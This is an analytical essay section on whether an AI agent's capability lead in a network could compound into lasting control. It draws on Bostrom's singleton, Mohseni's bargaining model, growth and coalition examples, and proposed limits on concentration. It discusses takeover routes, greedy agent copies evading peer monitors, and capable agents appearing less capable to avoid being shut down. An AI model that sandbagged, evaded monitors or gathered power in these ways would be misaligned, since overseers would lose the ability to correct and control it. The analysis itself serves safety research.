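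## Judging whether a lead in capability grows into lasting control

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours or a few dozen rounds. In a network that runs for years, the leading agent has time to turn a small advantage into a large one, and future agents may be far more capable than any that researchers have tested. But a large lead does not guarantee lasting control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentrated power also has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

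### The argument for a singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives a singleton two powers. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. A lead in capability could bring this about in four steps:

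1. A breakthrough in AI or another technology puts one agency far ahead.
2. The lead is large enough to overpower everyone else. Bostrom later named this a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The leader uses its advantage to stop the others from catching up.
4. Surveillance and other security technology let it suppress any challenge from within, so its rule could last indefinitely.

Whether a breakthrough puts anyone far ahead depends on the speed of progress. A six-month lead over the next project hardly matters if AI takes thirty years to go from human level to far beyond it, but if that takes three months, the leader finishes before its rival starts. Kokotajlo argued from historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that gradual progress could also produce a decisive lead, but he later added a note that the argument contained a big mistake.

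A team would need an enormous gain in productivity to overpower everyone else. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's argument, participants considered a team with a budget of $1 billion that becomes 10,000 times as productive. It would then match a team spending $10 trillion, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted is still a modest fraction of world output. Another participant objected that a project could target a small but decisive part of the world, such as its armed forces, or steal what others produce. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize a dominant firm's assets by force. He saw more danger in a sudden change in what resources are worth. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if what it owned, such as capacity for AI research, abruptly became the most valuable resource. He considered this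 unlikely but worth planning for.

A leader may also decline to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to subdue the rest of the world, although it is debatable whether it could have. Among AI agents, restraint varies widely by model. When Borah let one agent take whatever remained of a shared pool, GPT-4o-mini took 95.5% of it and Llama 3.3 70B took 87.4%, but o3 took only 20.5%. These figures show that the power to take everything does not determine how much an agent takes, though a simple game is weak evidence of how a superhuman agent would behave.

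The last step, permanence, makes the argument alarming. When a country adopts a ruinous system today, others may overtake it, its people may leave, and better-run countries give reformers a model. Bostrom notes that a bad singleton would face none of these corrections. He also notes that wider use of cryptography could work against a singleton by making strong central control harder.

A singleton doesn't require a dominant agent, though. Bostrom's definition also covers a democratic world republic, a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, and a world in which all sufficiently advanced agents share the same values. A network whose agents all run on one model might approach the last case with no agent in charge of the others.

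### Reasons to expect many centres of power

In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued against the idea that one project will suddenly pull ahead, because growth comes from many innovations, most of them small, that spread through the whole economy. A project that trades with others shares its gains with them and benefits from theirs. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) describes a related argument from 2009, in which Hanson held that a law all parties accept matters most. Under such a law, he argued, humans could live on the income from what they own, even if AI did all the work.

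Mohseni replies with a bargaining model. If a strong party cares nothing for a weak one, it will leave the weak one as well off as before they met only if

share the weak party needs < (1 − θ) + γ

Here θ is the fraction of the strong party's full output that it could produce alone, and γ is the fraction of that output that the weak party could destroy if cooperation ended. Suppose the strong party could produce 70% alone (θ = 0.7). The weak party's help is then worth at most 30% of the resources. If the weak party needs 35%, trade can't protect it. If it could also destroy 10% of the strong party's output (γ = 0.1), the limit rises to 40% and a deal is possible.

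The model is about humanity and AI, but its reasoning also applies to weak and strong agents. It suggests that trade protects the weak only while the strong need them or could be harmed by them. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. Laws don't remove the problem, because someone has to enforce them, and the enforcer might be unable to constrain a sufficiently strong agent. Mohseni assumes rather than proves that AI will need others less as it becomes more capable. If new tasks for the weaker party keep appearing, Hanson's account could be right.

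The engineer Eric Drexler expects superintelligent abilities to come from many separate services, each limited to particular tasks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports his view that AI development itself could become automated without any component being an agent that makes long-term plans, so nothing in the system would be trying to gain control. In the same review, Bostrom replies that people will have strong incentives to make specialized tools more general, because more general tools can do more. A collection of tools might also start to behave like an agent even if none of its parts does.

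In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) add an economic reason to expect many agents. A leading model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, which leaves a market for specialized agents. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) goes further and proposes that millions of narrow expert modules would already amount to general intelligence.

But even when specialists divide the work, one agent can still control who gets it. Tomašev and colleagues expect that a smarter orchestrator could abruptly turn a loose network into a generally intelligent one, and they want monitors to look for "intelligence cores", stable groups of closely connected agents. In an experiment in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents produced energy by solving tasks and elected one of their number, who either assigned scarce work or was a figurehead while the system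 assigned it at random. Giving the elected agent real authority raised inequality in energy by 0.149 on the Gini measure. Agents with this authority gave themselves more work. They also left fewer days with no work assigned, so the others had some reason to tolerate them.

### How a lead compounds

Suppose one agent has 20% of a network's resources, and its resources grow by 10% a month while everyone else's grow by 5%. The ratio of its resources to everyone else's starts at 0.25 and grows each month by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. The agent has half of all resources when the ratio reaches 1, after about 30 months, and 90% after about 77 months.

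If everyone grows at the same rate, the agent's share never changes, however fast that rate is. Only the gap matters:

| Monthly growth, leader and others | Leader's share after one year | Time until it has half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 20% | Never |
| 10% and 9% | 22% | Nearly 13 years |
| 10% and 5% | 30% | 30 months |
| 20% and 5% | 55% | 10 months |
| 10% and 5% at first, but the gap halves every three months | 24% | Never |

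The last row is the most important for judging a real network. The leader starts with the same advantage as in the 30-month case, but the others' growth rates gradually catch up, and the leader's share levels off at about 24%. A tester who measured the gap once and projected it forward would wrongly predict a takeover.

Holding half of the resources also doesn't necessarily give the leader control. After 30 months at 5% monthly growth, the other agents have over four times what they started with. Their share has shrunk, but they may still be free to refuse what the leader wants.

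### What widens or closes the gap

An agent's earnings compound only if it keeps them. An agent that earns 10% a month and hands half of that to its owner grows 5% a month, the same as a rival that earns 5% and keeps all of it.

An agent that copies itself can do more work at once. Copying is profitable only while each copy earns more than its computing costs, and copies that compete for the same customers reduce one another's earnings. An agent can also use copies to cast extra votes or provide fake references. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people.

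When agents copy themselves, the greedier versions may take over. In part of Mohseni's model, agents multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. If restrained versions leave 20% to others and greedy ones leave nothing, the greedy ones spread unless they face an average penalty of at least 20%. Monitors could prevent this by catching half of the greedy agents and confiscating 60% of their resources, for an average penalty of 30%. But if the monitors come from the same population and greedy monitors catch nobody, the average penalty falls as greedy agents multiply. Once more than a third of the agents are greedy, they take over. A leader that shares its gains today may therefore have successors that keep everything for themselves.

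Wealth can buy capability directly through access to computing. Hammond and colleagues point out that some newer systems perform better the more computing they use on each task, so whoever pays for more computing gets a better agent. If the better agent then earns more, that money can buy more computing and improve the agent again. A shortage of computing would slow this cycle for an agent that can't outbid its rivals, but would help one that already controls a large supply.

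Imitation makes a lead less likely to last. An agent that leads because it runs on a better model loses that advantage when its rivals' owners buy access to the same model, which may take only a few minutes. Rivals find it harder to copy advantages that come from private data, exclusive contracts or a model that nobody sells.

A more capable agent can also gain a position that keeps it ahead after others match its capability. Reid and colleagues call one version of this "substrate capture", in which a few agents gain so much influence over shared infrastructure, such as tool directories and reputation scores, that it keeps favouring them. Agents are already building some of this infrastructure. Signs of AI authorship on the servers that supply agents with tools rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. However, Reid and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed substrate capture at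 scale.

Owners have the most direct check on a leading agent, because they can withdraw its money, computing and permissions. But the owner profits from the agent's lead and may be the person least willing to stop it. The check also weakens if owners shut down agents for being too capable, because this gives capable agents a reason to appear less capable. Mohseni finds that even an agent whose goals match its owner's has this reason, provided it values continuing to operate. He recommends not basing decisions to stop an AI on its measured capability alone.

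### When weaker agents can combine

A leader with more resources than any single rival may still have fewer than all its rivals combined. The second to tenth most powerful countries could probably overpower the most powerful one if they united, but countries rarely form such an alliance.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A leader has 40 units of resources and six weaker agents have 10 each. To make the leader back down, the weaker agents must combine more than 40 units, so at least five of the six must join. An agent that joins loses 3. If the effort succeeds, each of the six gets a benefit of 5, including any that stayed out.

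| How many of the other five join | Agent's payoff if it joins | Agent's payoff if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer | −3 | 0 |
| Four | 2 | 0 |
| Five | 2 | 5 |

An agent does better by joining the coalition only if exactly four of the other five join. If it expects fewer to join, its effort would be wasted, and if it expects all five to join, it can free-ride by leaving the work to them. The coalition is therefore a public good, and it is a stable outcome for nobody to join, even though all six agents would be better off if five of them did.

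The leader can also block the coalition by paying two agents to stay out. Each would give up a net gain of 2, so a little over 4 in total is enough to stop a coalition that would have been worth 15 to the six agents after costs. If every member first put down a deposit of 3 that it would lose by leaving, the leader would have to pay over 10. But the deposits need a trustworthy holder, and that holder gains some power, as the enforcer of any contract does.

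Delay helps the leader. If the leader grows by 10% a month and the six other agents by 5%, after five months it takes all six to stop the leader, so the leader has to buy off only one. After nine months, all six together are too weak. The leader could promise not to exploit its later strength, but the others have little reason to believe the promise, since by then nobody will be able to enforce it. Mohseni therefore argues for binding a rising power while the others can still stop it.

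The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are an example of a divided opposition. Some participants in the KatjaGrace discussion first attributed the conquests to the superior technology of a few hundred men. Others pointed out that disease did much of the damage and that many local groups joined the Spanish, wrongly expecting to keep a favoured position afterwards. One participant thought an AI might take power in the same way, by advising one side in a human conflict.

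Weaker agents can have leverage over the leader without fighting it if the leader depends on something they supply. But in Mohseni's model, a leader that can buy the same thing from several identical suppliers plays them off against one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Suppliers keep their leverage if they control the supply jointly and none sells separately. This is easiest when they are few and can see one another's sales, and hardest for thousands of interchangeable agents.

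### How long leads last

Technological leads have varied in length. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and the Soviet Union's lead in launching satellites lasted four months. In the earlier growth example, four months of faster growth would raise the leader's share from 20% to 23%, while four years would raise it to 70%.

An agent that runs on a public model may lose its advantage much sooner, because its rivals' owners can switch to the same model or a newer one. One month of faster growth would raise its share only to just under 21%. But power could stay concentrated among developers if the best model always came from one of the same few companies.

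Public rankings of models leave out any stronger model that a developer keeps for itself. Rivals can't buy such a model, so an agent that ran on it could keep its advantage for longer. Being ahead by the same amount of time also gives a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If the best score on a benchmark rises by 12 points a year, a model that is one month ahead leads by one point. If progress were ten times as fast, it would lead by ten points.

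Benchmark scores don't measure money, contacts or permissions. An agent could stop being the most capable and still keep everything it gained while it was ahead. A tester could check for this by running a network until one agent has a clear lead, then giving every agent the leader's model. If the leader's share of resources or influence stops growing, its lead depended on capability. If the share keeps growing, the lead now depends on what the agent has already gained, and better models for the others won't be enough to undo it.

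### Inequality between agents and their owners

Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI systems might come to prefer dealing with other AI systems, either because these are faster, cheaper or always available, or out of bias. Preferential attachment could then give some of them a more central role than anyone intended. They also warned of a world in which "might makes right", where people with stronger or more numerous agents persuade and exploit people with weaker ones. At the time, they thought access to AI was not much more unequal than access to other internet services.

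*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that weaker agents predictably lose in negotiations, which fits the price differences in Project Deal. As remedies, it discusses a basic agent service for everybody and a system of credentials that would let people's agents deal only with agents of similar capability. Credentials would protect weak agents from bad bargains but could also shut them out of the most valuable trades. The paper adds that agents might reduce another kind of inequality by weakening the hold that large online platforms have over their users.

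In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose limiting concentration directly, through taxes on excessive accumulation of computing and power and automatic limits on agents that monopolize computing or create new agents too quickly. These measures would narrow the growth gap before a leader became too strong for the others to stop. But they need a central body to enforce them, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the network of agents itself, could capture that body and turn its powers against everyone else.
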